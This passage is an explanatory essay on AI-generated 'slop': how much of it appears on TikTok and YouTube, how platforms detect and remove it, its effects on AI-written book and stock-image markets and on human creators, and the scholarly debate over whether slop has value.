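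Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, with data from May 2026, repeated the YouTube test on TikTok and counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as slop. One of the report's subheadings reads "one in three", which contradicts this count. The first TikTok video was AI-generated, whereas the first 16 on YouTube were neither AI-generated nor brainrot.

Kapwing concluded that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. But AI video improved and spread in the seven months between the tests, so the comparison can't separate differences between the platforms from changes over time. The TikTok researchers counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals as slop, even if it was skillfully made, along with low-quality compilations that used AI scripts and voices. They would not have counted AI videos that looked real.

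Platforms have almost no data on new users. TikTok says it first shows them popular videos that suit a broad audience, adjusted for location and language, and then adapts to what they follow, like and scroll past. A new account can therefore show what the platform recommends by default. Children on a new tablet and adults who have just installed the app get a similar feed, which affects what they see next.

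A fresh account doesn't show what TikTok recommends to someone who has used it for three years to watch football and baking. Suppose new accounts make up 2% of all viewing and see 59% slop. If established accounts saw 10% slop, the overall share would be 11%. If they saw 40%, it would be slightly over 40%. Kapwing's test of a fresh account fits both cases equally well.

The test also used only one account, so its 500 videos are a sample of one. Each video depends on how the viewer treated the ones before it, so an early accident can affect all the later ones. If a researcher pauses to work out whether a video is AI-generated, the system counts the pause as interest. Kapwing does not report how long its tester spent on each video. Repeating the test with fifty accounts that all scroll at the same speed would show how much the result varies.

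Kapwing also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its customers make videos, and many of them dislike competing with slop, but its software includes AI video generators as well as editing tools. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the numbers, though surprising numbers bring a software company press coverage. Kapwing does acknowledge that it cannot tell whether the YouTube result came from the algorithm or from the large number of AI videos that people upload.

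For TikTok it also checked 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular hashtags, in 20 categories. Slop was very unevenly spread.

| TikTok category | Share that Kapwing counted as slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Only three of the 100 videos checked under #cartoonkids were made by people. Cartoons are easy to generate, and small children do not mind visual errors such as misshapen hands. AI has made little headway in fashion and fitness, perhaps because those videos depend on a particular person's body and clothes. A user's exposure to slop therefore probably depends heavily on what they watch, and an average for all of TikTok describes few individual feeds.

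AI videos will get harder to count. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a method that spread in autumn 2026, after Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model, in which a language model writes a program that draws an explainer video frame by frame. Because the method uses no video generator, the videos lack the melting fingers that testers look for. The first author's team makes three to five of them a day, and a person checks each one. Platforms have published no numbers on such videos.

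### How much of YouTube's viewing

YouTube has never published how much of what its users see, or of the time they spend watching, is AI-generated, but two public figures give a rough lower limit. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025), a *Guardian* article on Kapwing's research, reports that 278 of the 15,000 channels Kapwing surveyed, the top 100 in each country, contained only AI slop. Those 278 channels had more than 63 billion views in total. Shorts alone averages 200 billion views a day, according to Mohan, so it gets 63 billion in under eight hours.

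If the 278 channels had collected all their views within three months, they would have had about 0.35% of Shorts views over that period. Slop's true share of attention is surely higher, because the count leaves out every channel outside the national top 100 and every channel that mixes AI with other videos. But the 21% from the new account may be too high for ordinary users. The two figures differ by a factor of sixty, and only Google has the data to determine the actual share.

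The channels' share of YouTube's payouts also looks small. Kapwing estimated their income at $117 million a year, under 0.5% of the roughly $25 billion that YouTube pays out annually. If that estimate is as inflated as Garilao's earnings suggest, the share is even smaller.

### YouTube's removals

In January 2026 YouTube removed 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on Kapwing's list. It deleted 11, while the other five remained with no videos. The 16 channels had a combined 4.72 billion views and 35 million subscribers, according to Net Influencer. They included Cuentos Facinantes, which posted cheaply made videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*, and Imperio de Jesus, in which Jesus had to answer quiz questions correctly to defeat Satan or the Grinch.

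The 16 channels' views made up about 7.5% of the total Kapwing had counted across its 278 channels, and equal what Shorts gets in 34 minutes. Tubefilter (2026), which covers the online video business, reported that at least 18 channels had been removed or hidden and found that AI slop was still common among YouTube's most-viewed channels.

Mohan's letter, published the same month, lists "Managing AI slop" among the company's priorities. He promises to build on YouTube's existing systems against spam, clickbait and repetitive videos. He also celebrates the more than one million channels that used YouTube's own AI creation tools each day in December. Mohan argues that a platform should be slow to judge what is worthless, because once-odd genres such as videos of people playing video games are now mainstream.

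In April more than 200 organisations wrote to YouTube and Google asking for more action on AI slop aimed at children. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was developing AI labels for the YouTube Kids app but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

### The 130,000 channels

Researchers at Google, which owns YouTube, report a much larger number. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that a system at a "major" online video platform terminated 130,000 channels in six months. News stories generally took the platform to be YouTube. Fstoppers did so in its headline, *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, but warned readers to treat the paper as published research and not as a confirmed account of what runs on YouTube.

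The caution is justified because the number appears in only one version of the paper. A second abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), describes a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week and mentions no terminations. The full text, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a working system but also omits the number.

One part of the system searches for accounts that seem to share an owner or a script, using signals such as upload timing. Another turns each video's pictures, sound and transcript into a short written summary, which a language model uses to classify whether the channel is mass-producing templated material. The system acts when a cluster of related accounts also shares that kind of content, handling clear cases automatically and passing doubtful ones to people. Because new generators come out often, the researchers retrain only a small part of the model for each one.

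These are therefore networks of spam accounts, and the 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 clusters, an average of fewer than three each. The researchers name AI-generated scams, impersonation and gore among their targets. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) documents one such network, which used artificial newsreaders and made-up headlines about Russia's war in Ukraine. One channel, Expert News, claimed in January that a Russian attack had fully destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The system would probably miss a single popular channel about a monkey, because that channel would not be part of a cluster.

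It is also unclear how many innocent channels the system would remove, because the three versions of the paper contain several measures of error that lead to very different numbers.

| Published measure | Wrongly removed channels over six months, if it applied throughout |
|---|---|
| Under 0.05% of legitimate channels wrongly flagged, in weekly batches of 16,250 | Up to about 210 |
| Under 1% of decisions overturned | Up to about 1,300 |
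| 92–95% of automatic removals correct | About 6,500–10,400 |

The last row is too pessimistic, because the cluster check should rule out many mistakes the content classifier would make alone. The middle row is too optimistic. Fstoppers points out that overturned decisions include only creators who appealed and won, and that even they do not get back the subscribers and views they lost while their channels were down.

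The classifier misses some slop by design, to protect legitimate creators. For sexual content, it finds only 68% of the channels that break the rules. Finding the rest would mean removing more innocent people, which is the usual trade-off with AI detectors.

### Creators who never show their faces

Creators worry that YouTube will delete their channels, or leave them up but quietly stop recommending them. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. This hurts "faceless" channels, whose makers have for years narrated over maps, drawings or archive film. Constantin describes their material as entirely human-made.

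A face on screen is poor evidence that a person made the video. The TikTok channel Chloe VS History has an AI-generated presenter whom viewers easily mistake for a real woman, and AI also writes her scripts. A rule that rewarded faces would promote this channel over a historian who records only a voice-over. YouTube has not said that it uses such a rule. Its algorithm may have learned that viewers watch longer when they see a face, which would also harm the historian.

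YouTube has also begun to ask viewers to rate on a five-point scale whether videos feel like AI slop. These ratings have an advantage over a detector because they measure what annoys people, not which tool the maker used. But viewers have to guess whether a video is AI-generated, and they may give a realistic AI video a good score and a plain human slideshow a bad one. Most listeners in Deezer's test failed to tell AI songs from a human one, and commenters on Facebook praised cakes supposedly made by people who did not exist. Constantin also reports that creators suspect Google will use the ratings to train its own video models, which could then learn to make videos that people don't recognise as slop.

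Other platforms have chosen lighter measures. According to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Pinterest lets users limit the AI content in their feeds, and LinkedIn's new report button covers slop in comments. A report button is easy to add and gives irritated users something to do, but they can also use it against a person whose fluent writing they dislike. Nobody has yet published data on how often such reports are correct.

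Snapchat went further and stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of public clips, much as Deezer has done with songs. Meta, by contrast, says it ranks AI and human posts alike. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described AI-generated content as the third phase of social media, after posts by friends and posts by creators.

Under Meta's rule, recommendations depend only on whether people respond to a post. This protects faceless creators from losing reach because a classifier made a mistake. But treating all posts equally gives a maker who can post 3,650 times a year a large advantage over one who can post 52 times. Meta could keep the rule and reduce the imbalance by limiting how many posts it recommends from one owner, though it would then have to recognise when one person owns twenty Pages.

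### Feeds with nothing but AI video

Two companies tested demand for AI video directly by opening feeds that contained nothing else. Meta launched Vibes inside its Meta AI app on 25 September 2025, and OpenAI released its Sora app five days later. Sora turned a written description into a short clip with sound, and users could put themselves or consenting friends in it. People downloaded the app a million times in under five days, although they needed an invitation to use it.

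Downloads of the app fell by almost half in January 2026, according to estimates by Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores. In March, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

Vibes outlasted it, and early in 2026 Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app. In October 2025, Meta said people were generating over ten times as much media in the Meta AI app as before Vibes launched. That figure counts only what people made, and many of them may have enjoyed making a clip without ever watching anyone else's.

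Sora's closure is weaker evidence against demand for AI video than it looks, because OpenAI paid for the computing power behind every clip and had other uses for that power. A slop maker who posts on YouTube doesn't pay to run the platform. Still, a free app with a famous owner and an enormous launch could not keep people coming back for AI video alone. The spider-giraffe and the monkey reached their audiences in feeds that people had opened for other reasons, where watching one more clip took no decision.

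## Books and stock images: whether AI work displaces human work in a market

Shop records can help show whether AI work displaces human work, which counts of AI videos in a feed can't. Amazon shows a publication date, reader ratings and often a sales rank for each book. Stock image sites, which license pictures to publishers and advertisers, record who uploaded each picture and how often it sold. Economists have used such records to look directly for displacement. The results differ between books and images, but in both markets buyers can gain while human sellers lose.

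### How buyers can gain while sellers lose

Economists value variety because people's tastes differ. A longer list of novels makes it more likely that a reader will find one they want, so even a flood of mostly poor books can help readers if it includes some good ones that they can find. Human authors lose sales if readers buy the new books instead of theirs, but not if the new books sell only to people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

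Suppose ten human authors each sell a romance novel for $5 in a town of 1,000 readers, and 400 readers find one they like and buy it. Then AI novels arrive at the same price. Of the 400 buyers, 100 switch to an AI novel they like better, and 150 readers who used to buy nothing find an AI novel they like and buy it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human novels sold | 400 | 300 |
| AI novels sold | 0 | 250 |
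| All novels sold | 400 | 550 |
| Sales income of each human author | $200 | $150 |

No reader is worse off, and 250 are better off, but the human authors lose a quarter of their income. If the switchers each gain $1 from the better match and the new buyers each gain $2 after paying for the book, readers gain $400 in total.

Search time can reverse that result. If the 550 buyers each spend an extra dollar's worth of time getting past bad books, the search costs $550 and readers as a group lose $150. They break even if the extra time is worth about 73 cents per buyer. The authors lose a quarter of their income with or without the extra searching.

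### Three times as many books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses Amazon's search pages to count the English-language e-books released each month from 2020 to 2025, about ten million in all. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases of travel books grew ninefold and self-help books fivefold, while releases of education and teaching books fell slightly. Amazon told *The New York Times* that its own figures showed less growth but would not share them, according to FlowingData (2026).

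The two economists took a random sample of 48,193 titles and ran the 1,000-word preview of each through Pangram, the detector that most of the web studies used. They counted a book as AI if Pangram found any AI text in the preview. The share of AI books was close to zero until 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

The release counts can be used to check the detector. If AI caused all the growth from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month, two-thirds of the books now released would be AI books, which is close to what Pangram found. The counts also show whether human output fell, which Graphite's percentages for web articles could not. If 60% of 300,000 books contain AI text, the other 120,000 a month are human-written, slightly more than before ChatGPT. So far, AI books have added to human ones without replacing them.

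### Worse on average, better below the top

Amazon does not publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's success by its number of ratings, which closely tracks sales where both are known. They adjusted for age, since older books have had longer to collect ratings. They use "quality" to mean whatever makes people buy a book, which need not be literary merit.

AI books drew 61% fewer ratings than human-written books in the same category and month, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower. Much of the gap reflects which authors use AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by established authors, and less successful established authors used AI more than successful ones. In the eight subjects with data on authors over time, AI books in 2023 had 89% fewer ratings than other books, but only 35%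 fewer than other books by the same author. Both gaps had narrowed by 2025.

The average quality of books can fall while the number of good books rises. If 100 of the 1,000 books released in a month are good, and 2,000 more arrive of which only 5% are good, readers have 200 good books to choose from, though the proportion of good books has dropped from 10% to under 7%.

Something like this happened on Amazon. The economists tested 48,193 books for AI, drawn from a sample of 331,360. In the full sample, average success fell after 2022, especially in the categories that grew fastest. But the 700th most popular release in a category each month was more popular than the 700th had been before, while the top 200 were no more popular. So AI has added modestly successful books but, as far as these data show, no extra bestsellers.

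### What the extra books are worth to readers

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. A reader who would have paid $8 for a $5 novel gains $3. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how appealing each book was from its share of the market, then calculated the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. They estimated that AI books raised surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another, because an extra title adds little if readers consider books nearly interchangeable.

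Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of how much AI raises surplus has shrunk considerably. In the first version of their paper, in January 2026, they calculated that AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. A later version, summarised in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), put the gain at about 5%, or 10% if output stayed at its peak. It also estimated that surplus would have fallen by 13% if books had become worse without becoming more numerous. The versions make different comparisons, so the figures don't all measure the same thing. In the latest abstract, they say only that the gain is modest.

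The with-and-without calculation could not have shown a loss, because its formula assumes that readers lose nothing by ignoring bad titles. A longer list of books is therefore always worth at least as much as a shorter one. The calculation can show how large the gain might be, but it doesn't test whether there is one. It also counts every AI book as an addition, although some of their authors would have written a book anyway. The 7% applies only to that year's releases, so it would be smaller as a share of what readers gain from all books.

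An economist writing as Conversable Economist (2026) accepts the finding, provided readers can easily ignore the low-quality books. He reads a lot of mysteries and thinks AI would have improved some of the middling ones.

### Whether human authors lost

To look for displaced authors, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released in the eight subjects between 2008 and 2025. Authors who had debuted between 2010 and 2022 published at a steady rate until mid-2023, then published more than before. The ratings of human-written books also held steady. By this test, AI has not driven out established authors, but the test does not measure their income.

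Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, obtained income data in the form of daily sales for 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, mostly romance, fantasy and crime. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram. None of the books had a disclosure of whether they contained AI text.

| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of books | Share of revenue in the first 90 days |
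|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text grew from almost none to about 20% of sales between early 2023 and mid-2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. These books therefore have a much larger share of sales than AI music has of listening on Deezer.

The paper's most quoted figures show a fall in revenue per book, but it would probably have fallen without any AI. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per book fell 54%. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, an article for *Fortune*, presents this as money that human authors lost. But the data include only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter and most were old three years later. Even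 if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by early 2026, and novels tend to sell best when they are new.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compare books more fairly, by revenue in their first 90 days. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the fall is not just due to poor-selling AI books lowering the average. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35%.

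This fits crowding out, though the paper describes its evidence as associations, not proof of cause. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and fell only afterward. The genres also differ in other ways, and a boom in fantasy could have raised that genre's revenue regardless of AI. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and the paper presents its results as evidence for copyright lawsuits against AI companies, in which publishers have an interest.

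The two studies of books can both be right. If human authors write more books and earn less from each, the first study will show higher output and the second will show lower revenue. Self-published fiction is also where AI books compete most directly with human ones, especially in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow any number of books. Neither study reports whether human authors' total yearly income fell, which matters most to a working author.

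### Amazon's upload limit

In August 2023, Amazon searches were turning up mediocre AI-generated travel guides, cookbooks and novels that buyers could not easily tell from human work, according to Axios' *AI-generated books are infiltrating online bookstores* (2023). A month later, Amazon limited each user of Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon told users it had not seen a spike in publishing and was acting "to help protect against abuse". Amazon had a higher limit before but would not disclose it, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*.

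*Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Amazon lowered its KDP upload limit again in September 2026. Many articles still give the outdated limit of three a day.

| From | Limit on new titles | Most that one account could publish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3 a day | 1,095 |
| 2025 | 10 a week | 520 |
| 21 September 2026 | 2 a week in each format | 104 in each format |

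Under the newest limit, an author can release the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardbacks. Amazon considers exceptions for publishers who regularly release many titles. Amazon did not mention AI in its announcement, but Holloway thinks AI-generated titles have always been the obvious reason for the limits.

A cap on uploads does little to limit books uploaded from many accounts. The newest limit still allows dozens of books a year, which is how many the most prolific AI authors identified by Chakrabarty and colleagues published. It would stop someone like the romance writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year, or about four a week, only if all of them came from one account.

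Amazon also requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations to it, but it does not pass this information on to buyers. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived copies of the rule and found that its wording has not changed since it took effect. The publisher sells AI writing tools, but anyone can check the archived pages.

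Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book seller, went much further and rejected 45% of the titles people tried to upload. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, said this gave his staff more time for human authors, but the approach depends on Kobo rejecting the right titles.

### A market that labelled its AI images

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from a stock image site that labels AI work. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies this site, one of the largest, without naming it. The site holds almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each licence.

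In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them. For legal reasons it kept them out of some markets, mainly those for pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market and compared those that opened to AI with those that stayed closed. If sales rose by 50% in open markets and 10% in closed ones, for example, they would attribute the difference to AI. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds of market, such as a weak year for advertising. The researchers also needed no AI detector, and because the site charges the same price for every image, price changes could not distort the results.

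| Monthly measure | Estimated effect of admitting AI images |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% (about 940) |
| Sellers of human-made images | −23% (about 230) |
| New images | +78% (about 4,900) |
| New human-made images | About 800 fewer |
| Images sold | +39% |

The 800 lost images are about 13% of the number uploaded before. The number of human sellers fell by 23%, so those who left had probably been uploading fewer images than those who stayed. Adding the 800 back to the 4,900 gives about 5,700 AI images a month, or roughly half of all new images.

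Sales of human-made images fell substantially, so we can calculate a minimum for AI's share of purchases. If the site used to sell 100 images and now sells 139, and fewer than 100 of those are human-made, then at least 39 are AI images, or 28% of the total. AI's share of streams on Deezer is far smaller, but Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, whereas this site sold AI images alongside human-made ones.

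Buyers seem to have benefited. New images were 28% to 35% more varied and scored slightly higher on a quality measure that predicts how well an image will sell. Human-made images improved too, which suggests that the weaker artists left. But the average image was less likely to sell, so artists had to upload more to earn the same.

Human sellers fared better in markets for pictures of people than in others, because the site requires the consent of anyone whose likeness appears. Niche markets grew the most, as one would expect if buyers there had wanted pictures that nobody was making, but AI now makes almost all their new images.

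The comparison probably overstates the displacement somewhat. Artists sell in many markets at once, and some who stopped uploading to the open markets may have moved to the closed ones, which would make the closed markets look healthier and widen the gap. Others may have begun selling AI images themselves, so some of the loss of human-made work may not mean that artists left the market.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), a study of similar design, found an effect in the same direction among illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after image generators appeared. Illustrators cut their uploads more if they drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as those from Pokémon. They also avoided the tags attached to AI images and drew characters from a wider range of series.

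AI may have displaced image makers faster than authors because the products differ. Someone who needs a photograph of a woman at a petrol pump doesn't care who took it, and an AI picture can be good enough. Readers follow authors they know, and AI novels were much less popular than human ones in 2025. If this explanation is right, books will not be protected for long, because the popularity gap is closing.

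### What sales records miss

None of these studies measured how long buyers spent searching. The image site's staff check every submission for quality and originality, so its buyers don't see the worst material. Amazon has no comparable quality check, and its readers rely on star ratings, rankings and recommendations. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book might no longer appear among the related titles, because so many AI books match the same search terms. Readers who never see the book don't know what they missed, and the consumer surplus calculation doesn't include their loss.

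Sales records also count a book sold under a false name like any other. In The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, the journalist Andrew Lawler describes a supposed historian who published 13 books in one week, when Amazon's limit was ten. The books covered subjects that Lawler and others had spent years researching. One closely followed the archaeologist Eric Cline's book on the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. Cline said it "reads beautifully and is accurate", but it had no footnotes or bibliography. Reviewers were delighted with Whiting's work.

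In the surplus calculation, those reviewers count as a gain for readers, but Lawler expects researchers to have more trouble selling books on subjects that Whiting has already covered. Pen names also inflate the count of producers, because one person with 21 of them looks like 21 authors.

Readers who give up are the hardest to find in the data. In the classic account of a "market for lemons", buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the market shrinks. Goldberg and Lam think that labels helped the image site avoid this. Amazon's buyers have no such labels, and a reader who has been fooled twice may stop trying unfamiliar authors. That would hurt human authors with a first book to sell, while established authors would be unharmed or might even gain. The test for displaced authors missed these newcomers because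 it covered only authors who had debuted by 2022.

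## "Why Slop Matters" and the dispute over the word

When the stock image site admitted AI work, its buyers licensed 39% more images, and niche markets grew the most. Cody Kommers of the Alan Turing Institute in London and eight co-authors at American universities make a similar, more general argument in *Why Slop Matters*, posted in January 2026 and published in a journal that March. They argue that slop serves a purpose for the people who make and watch it, though they don't claim it is good, and that critics who dismiss it as pollution can't explain why so much of it keeps appearing.

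### Three typical features

Kommers and colleagues doubt that anyone will define slop precisely. They describe it as a family resemblance, in which examples have overlapping traits but no single trait is common to all of them.

"Why Slop Matters" attributes three features to typical slop. Superficial competence means an item looks as if it took skill to make but has little substance, craft or intention behind it. An AI-written memo has good grammar, and even Shrimp Jesus looks like a photograph. Asymmetric effort means somebody made the item with an easy prompt and far less work than it would have taken without AI. Mass producibility means people can make such items in bulk and use platforms that can spread them to a huge audience.

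The asymmetry Kommers and colleagues describe is between the effort of making something with AI and the effort of making it without, whereas the popular definition that Furze discusses compares the maker's effort with the reader's. A ten-second cat video easily meets the first criterion, since animating it by hand would take days, but it doesn't meet the second because it takes no effort to watch.

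Slop also varies in how far it serves a practical purpose, how closely it fits one person, and how surreal it is. A work memo has a practical purpose, a fake video of a relative is personal, and Shrimp Jesus is surreal.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist who studies online platforms, rejects all three features in a post that Belshaw reproduces with approval in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*. He argues that phone cameras, filters and automatic captions also let people make professional-looking videos with less work, and nobody calls those videos slop. Mass production isn't new either, he says, because channels were already pairing a robotic voice reading Reddit stories with footage of a mobile game. He is right that none of the features is unique to AI. But a family resemblance doesn't require that, and the comparison with working without AI makes sense as long as some people still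 work that way.

### Demand too small to pay for

The first half of the defence is economic. Kommers and colleagues write that people want more content than humans can supply, meaning that each person would enjoy particular things that nobody makes. Suppose 40 people would each pay $5 for a documentary about a flood in their village. Filming it would cost $3,000, so nobody does. If AI cuts the cost to $50, somebody can make it, and both the maker and the viewers gain.

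Their main example is a video made for one viewer. Many children would love a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear, and AI can make it even if he refuses to dance.

In a published reply, *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) first object that the example doesn't fit the definition. One child is not a mass audience, and a child who asks for that video has a definite joke in mind, so the result doesn't lack intention. Kommers and colleagues have a partial answer, since they allow for personal items that *could* be mass-produced. Still, a defence of slop needs a typical example, and this one is closer to a private joke. The reply also points out that nobody asked the father.

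The other examples in *Why Slop Matters* are more typical but much less appealing. An employee can use AI to produce endless dull documents, a dictator can generate propaganda, and a scientist can publish many trivial papers. In each case the slop serves the sender, but the recipients may not want it. The false security reports that curl received in 2025 also served a function in this sense, because each gave its sender a small chance of a reward.

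Kommers and colleagues themselves observe that content need not be very rewarding when it costs almost nothing to produce. This helps explain why people keep making slop even if it has little value, so its spread is poor evidence that anyone values it. If a clip costs five cents to make and a platform pays a dollar per thousand views, 50 views cover the cost. If 1,000 people each watch ten seconds of it and then swipe away annoyed, the maker earns a 95-cent profit. The viewers together lose nearly three hours, a loss that doesn't appear in the maker's accounts.

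How strongly continued production suggests that people want slop therefore depends on who pays for it. Most plays of AI music on Deezer came from bots, so those plays reveal nothing about taste. People choose which stock images to license and which e-books to buy, so their purchases are decent evidence that they wanted them, at least before opening them. Feeds fall somewhere in between, because viewers watch the content but didn't ask for it. In its announcement, which Read quotes, Merriam-Webster noted that people found 2025's slop annoying and also "ate it up".

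Nishal and colleagues go further, arguing that platforms create part of the appetite for endless content by designing their apps to keep people watching. They say this appetite shouldn't count as much as demand people already had. The newsletter essay *notes on slop* describes a similar loop in older media, where newspaper readers come to expect thin Sunday columns and would miss them, and a child who grows up on Hallmark films ends up wanting more.

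People learn nearly all their tastes, including good ones, from what is on offer, so "authentic" demand needs a test. The reply calls for interviews and surveys on why people watch or refuse slop, but it doesn't supply a test. One rough test is whether people seek out AI content outside a mixed feed. By that standard, demand for AI images was strong, but demand for AI video was weak, since the Sora app lost its users within months.

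In their reply, Nishal and colleagues also object that Kommers and colleagues consider only slop's downsides for the person who types the prompt. They list four downsides for everyone else: more power for large technology companies, energy use, loss of privacy for people shown without their consent, and political manipulation by sheer volume. They concede that all four apply to generative AI in general but argue that the quantity of slop makes them worse. They give no figures, so their list can't be used to decide whether slop does more harm than good. The consent objection doesn't depend on figures, though, because a single video can wrong the person in it.

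### Kitsch, and whether it matters that no person made it

The second half of the defence is about art. The American critic Clement Greenberg wrote the classic attack on kitsch, the commercial art and entertainment of the new urban masses. In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), he described it as a parasite that reduced real culture to tricks and formulas. He wrote that serious art imitates the processes of art and kitsch imitates its effects, which is close to what Kommers and colleagues mean by superficial competence.

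Two of Greenberg's targets were Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures. Musicians now call the songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues infer that critics who say slop is uniquely bad may be repeating Greenberg's mistake. According to an editor's preface to the essay, Greenberg later rejected much of it, including its definition of kitsch. But he still did not accept popular taste, and he decided that the real threat to high art came from middlebrow culture.

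Two examples of rehabilitation don't show how often it happens. If critics scorned a hundred genres and later admired five of them, a defender could still name two. Nishal and colleagues note that critics' past errors would equally support a revival of spam and clickbait. A defender of slop therefore has to explain why it is more like Rockwell's work than like junk mail.

They also give reasons to think it doesn't. Kitsch borrowed from recognised artistic standards, circulated as objects that many people knew, and gathered meaning over years as audiences and critics returned to it. Fan fiction, which scholars now take seriously, comes from communities whose members share conventions and give each other feedback. The reply argues that slop has no intention behind it, is often personal to one viewer, and is replaced by the next batch.

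The second of those reasons applies to the dancing father but not to Shrimp Jesus, which millions of people saw and joked about. Kommers and colleagues therefore have trouble supporting both halves of their defence with one kind of slop. The personal video fills a gap in supply but has no public to give it meaning, and the people who saw Shrimp Jesus had not noticed any gap for it to fill.

The lack of a human maker matters more for the value that comes from an artist's choices and skill than for the value that comes from what people do with an object. Someone who reconsiders a Rockwell picture can ask what he chose to paint and why, and can admire his skill, but there is little to ask about an image from a one-line prompt. Kommers and colleagues emphasise the value that comes from use. For example, somebody might use a generated picture of themselves walking on the moon to express a state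 of mind.

Formulaic images have mattered to people before. Francesco D'Isa, in an essay for The Philosophical Salon, describes the small paintings that people across Europe and Latin America hung in churches to give thanks for surviving a shipwreck or an illness. The scenes followed a formula, and only the handwritten inscription was unique, but the people who hung them were sincere. Sourojit Ghosh of the University of Washington has reported research from his lab in which AI images sometimes moved people who knew the images were AI-generated. Like kitsch, slop can come to matter to people, but the precedent of kitsch gives much less reason to expect that critics will one day admire slop's makers, except where a person shaped the result.

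Cheap culture has also trained artists. Scientific American's Béchard points to Grub Street, the London district where poor writers churned out pamphlets in the early 1700s and where Samuel Johnson earned his early living. B-movie studios gave early work to Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese. Those writers and directors practised their craft, however badly, while a person who posts ten generated clips a day mainly practises guessing what a ranking system will promote. That may or may not train them as an artist.

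### What Reddit users mean by it

The arguments above are about what audiences might want or find meaningful. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) examines what some of them wrote. Li and Banks, of Syracuse University, collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and 7 October 2025. Li read them all, labelled each idea, and grouped the labels into themes. Banks then checked the grouping, and the two revised it together.

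| Theme | Posts and comments | Share of the 516 | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | 59% | Fused bodies, cruelty to animals, plots that make no sense |
| Platforms that push it | 110 | 21% | Repetitive feeds, a "not interested" button that does nothing |
| Resistance | 103 | 20% | Blaming the makers, blocking channels, quitting |
| Entertainment | 80 | 16% | Guilty pleasure, nostalgia for the old YouTube |

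The shares add up to more than 100% because one post could raise several themes. In 43 posts (8%), people complained that slop was saturating feeds, and in 68 (13%), they said they enjoyed some of it. One person's "favorite brand" of slop showed thrill rides ending in disaster. In 92 posts, people objected to what the videos showed, such as kittens going into a blender. In only 35 did they reject something simply because a machine had made it. One of them wanted a human artist to redraw a picture with a message about accepting trans children.

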